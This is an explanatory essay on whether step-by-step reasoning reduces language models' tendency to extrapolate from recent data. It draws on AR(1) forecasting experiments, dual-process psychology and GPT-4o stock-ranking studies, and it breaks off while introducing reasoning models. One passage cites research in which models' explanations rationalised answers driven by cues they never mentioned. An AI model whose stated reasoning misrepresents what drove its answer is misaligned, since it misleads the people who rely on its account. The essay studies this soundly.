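# Whether step-by-step reasoning makes AI models extrapolate less from recent events

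## What heuristic extrapolation is and how it is measured

Heuristic extrapolation means making forecasts or choices by extending recent events further than the process that generates them warrants. An investor who buys a share because it rose last week may be doing it, and so may a baker who doubles the morning's batch after one busy Saturday. Economists and psychologists have documented the habit in people for decades, and they now find it in large language models as well. Many of these models can reason in writing before they answer. Whether this makes them rely less on recent events is disputed, and the relevant studies do not all measure the same thing.

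Heuristic extrapolation covers two habits. Recency weighting means giving the latest observations more weight than they deserve as evidence. Trend-following, which traders call momentum, means expecting the latest direction of change to continue. The two can give quite different forecasts from the same data, because recency weighting depends on the current level of a series and trend-following depends on which way it last moved.

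### Expecting reversal instead

The opposite mistake is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak in a random sequence makes a reversal more likely. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, estimate its size from an older experiment in which people wrote out sequences meant to look like coin flips. After three heads in a row, they wrote a fourth only 30% of the time. Averaged over the earlier flips, one head made another head about 40% likely. Rabin and Vayanos then imagine 100 coins flipped together, with heads counting +1 and tails −1. If 55 land heads, the total is +10, and someone who applies the fallacy to each coin expects a total of −1.98 on the next round. The correct expectation is zero, while someone who gives too much weight to recent results would expect a positive total.

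Belief in the hot hand is the idea that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely than usual to score again. Rabin and Vayanos derive this apparent extrapolation from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck must even out. Someone who believes this struggles to attribute a long run of good results to luck, and so concludes that something real has changed, such as a better manager joining a fund. In their model, such a person expects short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. A forecaster's reaction to two rises in a row is therefore a poor guide to the reaction after eight.

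It is also doubtful that belief in the hot hand was ever a fallacy. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that basketball records showed no such streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, proved that a common way of measuring streaks is biased. The bias appears even with three flips of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one flip that comes straight after a head. If the share of heads among those flips is calculated for each sequence, the average across the six is 5/12, not the 1/2 most people would expect. A player who looks streak-free on this measure is therefore somewhat streaky, and correcting for the bias reversed the 1985 study's conclusion. The blog Data Colada points out that a separate claim survives the correction, that people see more of a hot hand than there is. Testing that claim requires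 comparing the strength of the belief with the strength of the real pattern.

### A benchmark and a worked example

To judge whether a forecast over-extrapolates, it must be compared with the best possible forecast for that series. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable shock, so the best forecast of tomorrow's value is today's. In a series that returns to its average, that forecast is wrong by an amount that depends on how quickly the series returns.

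The standard way to put both cases on one scale is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

xₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(xₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

Here μ is the long-run average, ε is a random shock that averages zero, and ρ is the persistence, the expected share of a deviation from μ that carries over to the next period. When ρ = 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and when ρ = 1, the process is a random walk. The rational benchmark is the best forecast given the available information and the true process. It equals μ + ρ(xₜ − μ) for the next period and μ + ρʰ(xₜ − μ) for h periods ahead.

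Suppose a series has an average of 100, a persistence of ρ = 0.2, a latest value of 110 and a previous value of 104. A fifth of the ten-point deviation from the average carries over, so the best forecast is 102, regardless of the previous value. A forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.6 predicts 106, and one who repeats the last change of 6 predicts 116. If ρ were 1, the best forecast would be 110, and the forecaster who predicted 106 would have underestimated the persistence. The forecast of 116 would still be wrong, because past changes in a random walk don't help predict the next one.

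If the previous value is 120 instead of 104, the best forecast is still 102 and the recency weighter still predicts 106. The trend-follower projects another fall of 10 and predicts 100, which is closer to the best forecast than the recency weighter's prediction. Either habit can look harmless in a few forecasts, so researchers estimate both over many.

### Three measures

The most direct measure is perceived persistence, the persistence that a forecaster's answers imply. Write Fₜ(xₜ₊₁) for the forecast of the next value made at time t. The researcher fits a line through many forecasts:

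Fₜ(xₜ₊₁) = c + r·xₜ + uₜ

The slope r is the perceived persistence, and r above ρ means overreaction. In the example, r is 0.6 and the true persistence is 0.2, so the gap is 0.4 and the response is three times as strong as it should be. The measure works only if the process is an AR(1) and the forecaster has no information except its past values, which in practice means a laboratory. It can also fail to distinguish the two habits. A forecaster who always repeated the last change in this series would have a slope of 1.8, because the latest value and the latest change tend to be high together. Adding the previous value xₜ₋₁ to the regression separates the habits, since a trend-follower gives that value a negative weight. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) use perceived persistence to test language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*.

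Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true process or everything the forecaster knew. Economists therefore look at how forecasts change, and regress the forecast error on the forecast revision:

xₜ₊₁ − Fₜ(xₜ₊₁) = a + b·[Fₜ(xₜ₊₁) − Fₜ₋₁(xₜ₊₁)] + vₜ

A negative slope b indicates overreaction, meaning that when forecasters revise upward, the outcome tends to fall below the new forecast. Suppose the forecaster who perceives 0.6 had also forecast this period one step earlier, when the series stood at 104. That forecast would have been 100 + 0.36 × 4 = 101.44. When the series then reaches 110, the forecast rises to 106, a revision of +4.56. The outcome will on average be 102, an error of −4. Over a long series, this forecaster's b is about −0.52. A rational forecaster would have revised from 100.16 to 102, and both the average error and b would be zero.

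Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) describe three weaknesses of this slope in the manuscript version of *Overreaction in Expectations*. When persistence is low and forecasts are nearly rational, revisions almost vanish and the estimate becomes very imprecise. The slope's size also depends on the earlier forecast, so it does not directly measure the degree of overreaction. Finally, random noise in the forecast pushes b below zero by itself, because noise that raises the revision also lowers the error. This matters for language models, whose answers to the same question can differ from run to run. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, still use this slope for their laboratory test of Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters anyone can download.

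For share prices the usual tool is a regression of forecasts on lagged returns, that is, on the gains and losses of the past several weeks or months. Da, Huang and Jin (2018), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, applied it to Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the coming week. A stock ranked first scored 10 and one ranked last scored 1. The data cover 1,045 users and 293 stocks. Each of the past twelve weekly returns first gets its own coefficient. A second version compresses the twelve into two numbers:

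Forecast = λ₀ + λ₁ · Σ wₛRₜ₋ₛ, with weights wₛ proportional to λ₂ˢ

R is the return s weeks before the latest one, and the weights add up to one. λ₁ measures how strongly past returns move the forecast overall. λ₂, between zero and one, measures how much each older week counts relative to the week after it, so a low λ₂ means the forecast depends mostly on the most recent returns. With a long enough history, the coefficient on the latest return is λ₁(1−λ₂), which summarizes extrapolation in one number.

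Da and colleagues estimated λ₁ at 34.12 and λ₂ at 0.549, which gives a summary measure of about 15.4. A return from four weeks before the latest one carried about 9% of the latest one's weight. Users who worked in finance had a lower λ₁ (26.35) and a higher λ₂ (0.773). Their summary measure was about 6.0, compared with 15.1 for other users. These values are in ranking points, so they are not directly comparable with coefficients from a study that asked for percentage returns.

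A positive coefficient on past returns doesn't prove that the users are wrong, since returns might really persist. Da and colleagues ran the same regression on the stocks' actual later returns and found a significantly negative λ₁. The users expected recent winners to do better the following week, but those stocks tended to do worse.

### How people forecast a simple series

Tests of heuristic extrapolation in language models often copy a human experiment from *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023) by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues. In its baseline version, 207 people recruited through Amazon's online labour market each saw 40 past values of an AR(1) series with a mean of zero. Each person's series had one of six persistence levels, with roughly 30 people per level. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process". In each of 40 rounds, participants forecast the next two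 values and then saw the first of them. They earned more for more accurate forecasts.

| True persistence ρ | Perceived persistence r | Gap r − ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Overreaction was strongest where persistence was lowest. People treated nearly half of a purely random movement as lasting, but their forecasts of the random walk were almost perfect. Too little data cannot explain the result, because Afrouzi and colleagues gave the same past values to an ordinary statistical regression, and its forecasts implied about the true persistence at every level. People's response to the latest value also showed no sign of the gambler's fallacy, since it was strongly positive even at ρ = 0. People may respond differently to coin flips because everyone knows how a coin works, whereas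 these participants had to guess what kind of series they faced.

Most of the error was recency weighting. In their *Internet Appendix*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues break the forecasts down by the weight on each past value. At ρ = 0, the latest value got 0.45 and the one before it 0.03, with no sign of trend-following. At ρ = 1, the weights were 1.16 and −0.19, so people projected a little of the last change forward. When the researchers pooled all six levels of ρ and fitted the trend rule xₜ + φ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), φ was −0.07, slightly against the trend. That figure understates trend-following somewhat, because the rule forces the two weights to sum to one, and people gave the latest value a weight far below one when persistence was low.

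Training in the subject did not help much. Among 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, those who learned that the series was an AR(1) perceived a persistence of 0.65, compared with 0.56 among those who did not. The true value was 0.2, and the difference between the groups was well within chance. Paying more for accuracy had no detectable effect on the bias, but redirecting attention reduced it. Overreaction fell when the screen showed a red line at zero. It also fell when participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before they could forecast.

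Afrouzi and colleagues explain all this with a model in which people are unsure of the long-run average. The latest value comes to mind for free and serves as a first guess at the average, while consulting older values costs effort, so people stop early. With the true average set to zero, the forecast is

Fₜ(xₜ₊ₕ) = ρʰxₜ + (1 − ρʰ)·k·xₜ + noise

where k is the share of the first guess that survives. The slopes in the table imply a k between 0.45 and 0.63 at every persistence below 1. The misjudgement of the average hardly varies, in other words. It does more damage at low persistence because there the forecast depends more on the average.

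The worked example shows how misjudging the average differs from misperceiving ρ. Someone who knows that ρ is 0.2 but takes the average to be 105 forecasts 106, the same as someone who perceives ρ as 0.6. But for ten periods ahead, the person with the wrong average forecasts 105, while the person with the wrong ρ forecasts 100.06. In the experiment, overreaction grew with the forecast horizon, which fits a wrong average and is evidence against a wrong ρ as the main cause. However, telling participants that the average was zero reduced the bias by only about a third, and the statistical evidence for even that reduction was weak. If not knowing the average were the only cause, the bias should have disappeared.

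Researchers are still studying the cause of overreaction. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, test three possible causes in the laboratory: overconfidence in private information, misperceived persistence, and "diagnostic expectations", in which forecasters exaggerate whatever the news rationally implies. At ρ = 0 the latest value carries no information about the next, so diagnostic expectations predict no overreaction, and the 0.45 in the table is evidence against them. Forecasters do not always overreact. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts' sales forecasts for most firms moved too little with the news, though the slope b was still lower for firms whose sales growth was less persistent.

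### Kinds of explicit reasoning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The forecast therefore depends on anything the model writes first. For example, if the model writes that the 40 values average 100, it can use that average in its forecast. Researchers have several ways to get a model to write intermediate steps like this, and the methods are not interchangeable.

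Chain-of-thought prompting means asking for intermediate steps in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to think step by step before giving a number. Gao and colleagues group it with other changes of wording, such as telling a model to play a role, because none of them changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that turn its input into output. They argue that correcting a bias stored in the parameters requires changing the parameters.

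A reasoning model is one that its developer trained to write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, whether or not the user asks for it. This training changes the model's parameters, which prompting does not, so an argument about prompts is not enough to predict how a reasoning model will behave. Comparing a reasoning model with an older chat model also mixes the effect of the reasoning with the effects of every other difference in their training.

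Some models also let users adjust the reasoning effort, either with a setting such as low, medium or high, or with a cap on reasoning tokens. If reasoning can be turned off, researchers can run a same-weights comparison, which tests one model with reasoning on and off so that nothing else differs. These settings only request or limit reasoning, so a model allowed 10,000 tokens may stop after 300. A study of whether longer reasoning reduces bias therefore has to count the realised reasoning tokens, which are the ones the model actually wrote.

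## Four views of what reasoning does to an intuitive forecast

Psychologists have long studied how deliberation affects quick judgements. Their work and newer arguments from economists who study language models support four expectations about written reasoning. It could correct an intuitive forecast, leave it unchanged, or push it further towards recent events. The fourth view is that the effect depends on how able the model is and what it has to forecast.

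### Reasoning corrects the forecast

For the earlier series, with an average of 100, a persistence of 0.2 and a latest value of 110, the best forecast is 102. A model that reasons before answering can calculate the average of the past values, estimate how much of each earlier deviation carried over, and shrink the latest deviation accordingly. With 40 past values, the estimated persistence has a standard error of about 0.15, but the regression by Afrouzi and colleagues showed that such errors do not add up to overreaction. When forecasting share prices, the model can also recall that recent winners often do worse soon afterwards.

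The idea that thinking can correct a first impression comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which separates fast, intuitive processes from deliberate ones. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation may or may not intervene. They define deliberation as thinking that uses working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) and allows a person to consider hypothetical situations. Deliberation is often slow and accurate, but their definition requires neither.

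Intuitive numerical forecasts tend to be too extreme. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that intuitive predictions are non-regressive, meaning that people predict an outcome as extreme as their impression of the case. Someone forecasting the series above this way would see a value ten points over the average and predict another one. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, describes a later explanation by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face. A forecaster asked how high the series will be next might report how high it is now. People can replace that answer after thinking carefully, but they often keep it.

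Experiments on belief bias show deliberation overriding a default. Participants judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, for example whether "nothing addictive is cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap" together imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion does not follow but is believable, and participants accepted 71% of such arguments, compared with 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Evans and Stanovich point out that time pressure, or a second task that occupies working memory, makes people follow belief more and logic less. If these conditions only made the problems harder, the extra errors should look like guesses rather than follow belief.

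A reasoning trace, like working memory, holds intermediate results for later steps to use. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reasons from this analogy that if the trace works like human deliberation, bias should shrink as the model deliberates more.

Deliberation does not guarantee a correct answer, though. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every correct response. Wim De Neys, another psychologist, criticizes the assumption that intuition cannot produce some kinds of answer. If he is right, a model's immediate forecast may sometimes need no correction from reasoning.

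*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst, 2024) cites evidence that people are quicker to predict that a streak will continue than that it will reverse, and that they predict reversals less often under time pressure or mental load. Infants expect streaks to continue, while the expectation of reversal appears in elementary school and peaks among college students. So extrapolation seems to be the intuitive response, and thinking seems to weaken it. But for independent coin flips, expecting a reversal is also wrong. Similarly, reasoning could lower a model's perceived persistence from 0.6 to −0.2 when the true value is 0.2. The model would extrapolate less, but its estimate would still be off by 0.4.

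A test of the correction view therefore has to measure how far forecasts are from the rational benchmark. The view would be wrong if a model wrote a substantial trace with reasoning switched on, but its forecasts stayed as far from the benchmark as before. The evidence against it would be especially clear if the trace contained a correct average that didn't affect the forecast.

### Reasoning leaves the habit alone

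Gao and colleagues trace extrapolation to the text models learn from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, including financial journalism, analysts' reports, earnings call transcripts and posts on investment forums. In much of this writing, people treat a firm's recent performance as a guide to its future. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Gao and colleagues argue that this second stage changes the model's tone and how well it follows instructions, but does not correct what the model learned earlier about how data behave. It may even reinforce extrapolation, because the people who judge the answers may extrapolate too.

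On this account, reasoning does not reduce extrapolation, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the direct answer. If pretraining has made "the upward trend should continue" a likely sentence after a rising series, the model is likely to write that sentence in its trace and then base its forecast on it. Something similar may happen in people. *Metacognitive Awareness and the Hot Hand* concludes in its subtitle that no amount of awareness will make strong believers avoid the heuristic while they are winning.

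Gao and colleagues support their account with experiments on Qwen3-32B. Neither telling the model to act as a rational investor nor warning it about extrapolation removed the bias, but retraining it on rational forecasts made the bias statistically insignificant in their laboratory task. Neither prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The retraining result shows that changing the model's parameters is enough to remove the bias, but such a change may not be necessary.

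The argument from parameters also has a gap. The parameters that store a bias also store how to calculate an average and what regression to the mean is, and reasoning that uses this knowledge might correct the bias. So even if a bias is stored in the parameters, it may not still control the forecast once the model has written out a calculation.

In its strict form, this view is the easiest of the four to refute. A single model would refute it if switching on reasoning, with the parameters unchanged, reliably moved its forecasts to the benchmark. That result would not refute a weaker form, in which reasoning helps only after developers have trained the model to reason well about such problems. A study with few forecasts may find no significant effect of reasoning because it is too small to detect one, and that result is easy to mistake for support.

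### Reasoning strengthens the habit

Some kinds of extrapolation require more calculation than others. Suppose the last three values of the series were 100, 104 and 110. Repeating the latest change gives 116, as before. But the change grew from 4 to 6, and a forecaster who expects it to grow by 2 again predicts 118, while one who expects it to grow by 50% again predicts 119. The more elaborate calculations give forecasts further from the correct value of 102. A model with room to reason can fit curves that it would not have fitted in an immediate answer, and its arithmetic may be correct throughout.

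Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found signs of this in simulated markets where language models forecast an asset's price. When the price rose far above the value implied by its dividends, the models' written justifications tended to contain more of this non-linear extrapolation and fewer mentions of that value.

Reasoning might also strengthen a first guess by building a case for it, which psychologists call rationalisation. A classic demonstration uses a card puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone.

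Evans recounts how he and Wason explained these choices in 1975. People tended to pick the cards that the rule mentioned, which is known as matching bias. They didn't mention this when they explained their choices, and instead said they were trying to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that the participants were using conscious reasoning to rationalise choices that had unconscious causes.

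In the follow-up experiment, reported in *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976), Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to the same problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in them. The experimenters had supplied the solutions, so people could not have been remembering how they reached them. This makes it less plausible that an explanation given afterwards is just a poor memory of real reasoning.

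The parallel with language models is imperfect, because a trace comes before the answer. A trace can only be a rationalisation if the model is already leaning towards a particular forecast when it starts to write. Kraishan cites research in which models' explanations rationalised answers that depended on cues the explanations never mentioned, so this is possible. But defending a first guess of 106 would ordinarily leave the forecast at 106. To make extrapolation stronger, the defence must also remove some doubt that had kept the forecast lower, or add new reasons to go higher. For instance, a model can easily produce a story about growing demand for a company that is already growing.

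Gordon Pennycook's three-stage model includes both rationalisation and correction. A problem first prompts one or more intuitive answers. If the person then detects a conflict between them, deliberation begins, and it can end in either justifying the original answer or abandoning it. In forecasting, one source of conflict would be noticing that earlier high values did not last. This is consistent with Afrouzi and colleagues' finding that people overreacted less when they had to click on an older value before forecasting. A reasoning trace that discusses only the last three values, however long, gives an AI model little reason to change its initial forecast.

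If reasoning strengthens the habit of extrapolating from recent events, perceived persistence should rise when reasoning is switched on, specifically in series where the trace contains a fitted curve or a story about the trend. This view would be wrong as a general claim if reasoning consistently brought forecasts down to the benchmark, even if the traces contained rationalisation, because a model can justify its first guess without raising it.

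### The effect depends on ability and environment

Fitting a curve takes some ability, and recognizing that a curve is the wrong tool may take more. Saxena and colleagues suggest this pattern in price bubbles, which they associate with middling capability combined with aggressive forecasting. In a loose human parallel, Evans notes that people with higher cognitive ability solve more syllogisms correctly but show about as much belief bias as others. They may deliberate no more often than others, but succeed more often when they do.

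The value of overriding a quick, intuitive response also depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign for intuition when it offers useful, well-practised cues and nobody is exploiting those who rely on them. In a hostile environment, usable cues are missing, or other people have arranged them for their own advantage. The same quick response can be accurate in a benign environment and harmful in a hostile one.

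A market shows why following a trend can even be the right response. In the simulations of Saxena and colleagues, an asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, which justifies a price of 3/0.05 = 60. The actual price is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If five of six participants forecast 100 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 92. Participants earn nothing when a forecast misses by more than 7, so the sixth goes unpaid. The best forecast therefore depends on what the others expect, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that it is rational for a participant surrounded by trend-followers to switch to following the trend. This is not heuristic extrapolation as long as the forecast goes no further than the price process warrants, and scoring such a forecast against the value of 60 would wrongly show a bias.

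Dorst makes a more general case that apparent fallacies can be reasonable. He imagines people who do not know what kind of process they are watching, only that each of two outcomes happens half the time in the long run. The process may be steady, like independent coin flips. It may be "switchy", so that a streak makes a reversal more likely, or "sticky", so that a streak makes a continuation more likely. These people are Bayesians, who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Their probability that a streak continues is

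P(continue) = 0.5 + c · [P(sticky) − P(switchy)]

where c is how far a streak of that length would shift the odds if the process were sticky or switchy. In Dorst's main version, c is 0.24 after three identical outcomes. Someone who gives 40% to switchy, 40% to steady and 20% to sticky therefore puts the chance of a fourth at about 45%.

Suppose the process is in fact steady, and people start with equal confidence in all three possibilities. Sticky processes produce long streaks, which steady ones rarely do, so people soon have evidence against stickiness. Switchy processes produce short streaks, and their results look more like those of a steady process. People therefore take longer to rule out switchiness, and on average they expect reversals in the meantime. A long enough streak then becomes evidence for stickiness and leads people to expect it to continue. In Dorst's simulations of people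 who had seen 50 outcomes, the average probability they assigned to continuation was 48.8% after a single outcome, 47.7% after a streak of three and 61.8% after a streak of eight.

Rabin and Vayanos derived a similar switch from expecting reversals to expecting continuation, but they built a mistaken belief in reversals into their model. The simulated people in Dorst's model start without that belief. With perfect memory, they get close to the truth quickly, and after 150 outcomes they put the chance that a streak of three continues at about 49%. The error lasts longer with limited memory, and a simulated person who has seen 1,000 outcomes but remembers only the number of hits in each of 20 blocks still puts that chance at about 46%. Dorst shows that the model reproduces the broad patterns in human data but leaves a detailed statistical fit to later work.

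Experiments support the idea that people respond to what they think is producing the data. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) showed participants sequences of eight outcomes from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. They propose that people expect reversal or continuation based on their mental models of these mechanisms, and that the strength of their belief in a particular long-run rate moderates this effect. Dorst reads their data as showing that people take longer to start expecting continuation from a familiar random process than from an unfamiliar one such as a share price.

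Limited data cannot justify every overreaction, however. Suppose a forecaster expects a persistence of about 0.8, give or take 0.3, before seeing any values. If 40 values of a purely random series then give an estimate of zero, Bayesian updating lowers the expectation to about 0.17. The people whom Afrouzi and colleagues tested perceived a persistence of 0.45. Limited memory explains such an error better in people than in a language model, which has all 40 values in its prompt but may still fail to use them. Reasoning should help most when the model neglects values in its prompt, and least when there are too few values to identify the process.

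The view that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the setting can fit almost any mixture of results, so its supporters have to say in advance which models and settings should show which effect. One such prediction is that reasoning increases extrapolation in weaker models and reduces it in stronger ones. Another is that a model will treat the same numbers differently when the prompt describes them as a company's earnings than when it describes them as the output of a random device. The view would be wrong if reasoning had the same effect on weak and strong models in every setting.

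### The questions that divide the views

The easiest test is to prompt a model to reason step by step and see whether its forecasts change. If prompts cannot change the model's habit of extrapolating from recent events, the forecasts should stay the same. But they may also stay the same because the model did not follow the instruction, or because it is a reasoning model that would have written a trace anyway.

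Comparing the same model weights with reasoning on and off is a better test of these views. Suppose the true persistence is 0.2 and a model's forecasts imply 0.6 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, correction would bring the figure towards 0.2, a fixed habit would leave it near 0.6, and rationalisation or curve-fitting might raise it further. An average can hide opposite effects, since a model may correct its first guess in some traces and exaggerate it in others. Testing whether ability matters also requires running several models on the same series.

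If reasoning corrects an intuitive forecast, its benefit may still level off as the trace gets longer, because little is left to correct once the model has worked out the average and the persistence. But the bias should not keep growing with the length of the trace. If it does, that would suggest that models are using the extra reasoning to justify extrapolating the trend.

Results for forecasts also may not apply to choices. A forecaster can usually see the whole series, while someone choosing repeatedly between options may see only the payoffs of the options already tried. A model that averages a series correctly might still return to whichever option last gave a good payoff. The benchmark can also change, because giving recent payoffs extra weight is sensible when payoffs drift over time.

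The last disagreement is about whether the trace shows what caused the forecast. If the model corrects itself by calculation, changing the average written in the trace should change the forecast. If the trace is a rationalisation, the forecast should barely move, and the stated reasons should change to fit it, as they did when Evans and Wason supplied the answers. Reading the trace isn't enough to tell which is happening, because a good rationalisation looks the same as reasoning that determined the forecast.

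## Whether prompting for reasoning lowers the weight on recent data

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model reason, and the most detailed test of whether it reduces the weight a model puts on recent data uses share prices. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with GPT-4o, a chat model released by OpenAI in 2024 that writes no reasoning trace unless prompted to. They measured how strongly its forecasts depended on the latest returns, then reworded the prompt and measured again.

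### Ranking stocks by their past returns

Chen and colleagues entered GPT-4o in 1,283 of the Forcerank stock-ranking contests. The prompt listed each stock's returns for the past twelve weeks but left out the company names so the model could not recall what happened next.

GPT-4o relied on the latest week's returns much more than people did. If one stock had gained ten percentage points more than another that week, GPT-4o ranked it almost four places higher, other things equal, while people ranked it a little over one place higher. The previous week's return had less than a tenth as much effect on GPT-4o's ranking as the latest week's. On the summary measure of extrapolation, λ₁(1−λ₂), GPT-4o scored 38.03 and people scored 12.19. (The higher estimate for people by Da and colleagues comes from a different sample of contests.) The stocks' actual returns did not support this extrapolation. The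 latest week's return had no significant effect on the following week's, and the returns from the three weeks before it had significantly negative effects.

When Chen and colleagues added trading data and accounting figures to the prompt, the coefficient on the latest week fell only from 38.8 to about 37. The other information people could draw on, such as news and company accounts, may therefore explain little of why past returns mattered less to them.

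They also ran the regression with ranks instead of returns, and this version shows most clearly that GPT-4o was more or less repeating last week's ranking. The latest week's rank had a coefficient of 0.91, and the past ranks together explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers. When the same regression was run on the ranking that actually followed, the latest week's coefficient was −0.02.

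The contest format exaggerates this tendency, though. A forecaster who believes that only 1% of last week's differences between stocks will last would still do best to repeat last week's ranking, as would one who expects all of the differences to last. The contests therefore show that GPT-4o expected returns to continue, but not to what extent.

The result did not depend on the label or the period. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same numbers but described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flow, and the coefficient on the latest figure was 39.5. This counts a little against the idea that a model's extrapolation depends on its assumptions about what produced the data. But both labels are financial, and a prompt about a roulette wheel might have given a different result. In newly constructed contests, the coefficient was 23.3 for weeks before the end of GPT-4o's training data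 and 25.6 for weeks after it, so the model was probably not relying on memorized information about the period.

### Rewording the prompt

Chen and colleagues compared prompts on a simpler task with a single series. They gave GPT-4o the past twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked whether the market would go up, stay level or go down over the next six months. They scored these answers as 1, 0 and −1, and regressed them on the twelve returns for 438 months between 1987 and 2024. The coefficient on the latest month was 9.17, so a return ten percentage points higher raised the answer by about 0.9, almost the full step from "level" to "up". None of the twelve returns was significantly related to the market's move over the following six months, so the returns alone gave no good reason to change the answer from month to month.

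In a survey of American individual investors, the same coefficient was only 1.42, less than a sixth of GPT-4o's. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the survey score averages many people who disagree, so it moves less than a single model's answer. If each coefficient is divided by the standard deviation of its own series, GPT-4o's is about 1.6 times the investors'.

Chen and colleagues then tried four additions to the prompt. One was the sentence "Think step by step when creating your response." Another was an instruction to analyse the data and consider an appropriate model, and a third was an instruction to consider human biases and avoid them. For the last, they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt using the findings of a 2014 paper by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer. The rewritten version included a warning that investors often expect recent returns to continue and that such expectations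 predict poorly. It also included an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse or persist.

| Prompt | Weight on latest month | Weight on month before | Latest three months' share of all twelve weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.17 | 5.38 | 46% |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 6.41 | 54% |
| Apply an appropriate model | 7.61 | 6.58 | 49% |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 5.27 | 56% |
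| Specific warning about extrapolation | 6.21 | 4.43 | 46% |

Asking for step-by-step thinking left the weight on the latest month almost unchanged. Each figure in that column has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6, so the difference of 0.11 is too small to distinguish from chance. The weight on the month before rose by about one, which could also be chance. If the instruction had any effect, it made GPT-4o depend slightly more on the latest three months and less on the rest of the year.

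Telling GPT-4o to apply a model cut the latest month's weight by 17%, but most of that weight moved to the month before, and the latest three months together had as much weight as at baseline. Only the specific warning produced a fall clearly larger than chance, at 32%. Even then, the latest three months kept the same share of the total weight, so GPT-4o responded less to past returns in general but was as biased towards recent ones as before.

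It is doubtful whether the step-by-step prompt made GPT-4o reason at all. All the prompts asked for an answer in JSON, a rigid data format, with one field for the prediction and one for the model's confidence, which left no room for intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o wrote any. The figure of 9.06 is good evidence that the phrase "think step by step" does not help by itself, but weak evidence about written reasoning.

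The same phrase also had little effect in a second task, where GPT-4o saw up to ten years of monthly returns for one stock and forecast the next month. Its forecasts exceeded the historical average by 0.61 percentage points at baseline and by 0.56 when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. This task used the same kind of answer format. Chen and colleagues excluded 15 of the 500 baseline prompts because the responses contained explanatory text or were otherwise unusable.

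Clifton Green, one of the study's authors, discussed the results in a January 2026 talk for a Princeton webinar series. According to the written summary, Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, the prompts removed at most a third of the extrapolation, which suggests that fixing the problem requires changing the model itself, for instance by retraining it. That may be right, but the experiment did not test the main alternative, a prompt that makes the model show its calculations before it answers.

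Bini and colleagues tested a prompt that required written working, but on choices between gambles rather than forecasts. They told twelve models from 2023 and 2024 to list the possible outcomes of each option, work out how much each outcome was worth to them, weight these values by probability and add them up, showing the steps. They also told the models to act as rational investors. This procedure did not reduce the models' biases on three classic questions about risk.

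A summary of the known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues suspect that the summary contained too much information. The result may differ from that of GPT-4o's specific warning because the summary described five effects at length, while the warning named one error and gave the model one thing to check.

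Some of the study's evidence favours deliberation. The models had to label each answer as based more on intuition or more on analysis and calculation. On questions about preferences, answers labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. A one-sentence instruction to think like a rational investor made that label more common by about 11 points. But a model may apply the analytical label to questions it finds easy to calculate, in which case the correlation wouldn't show that analysis made the answers more rational. The instruction raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs, which include those on extrapolation, by only about 3 points.

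### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model reasons separately from its answer, so an answer format that leaves no room for reasoning matters less. Chen and colleagues gave the baseline market question to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not one.

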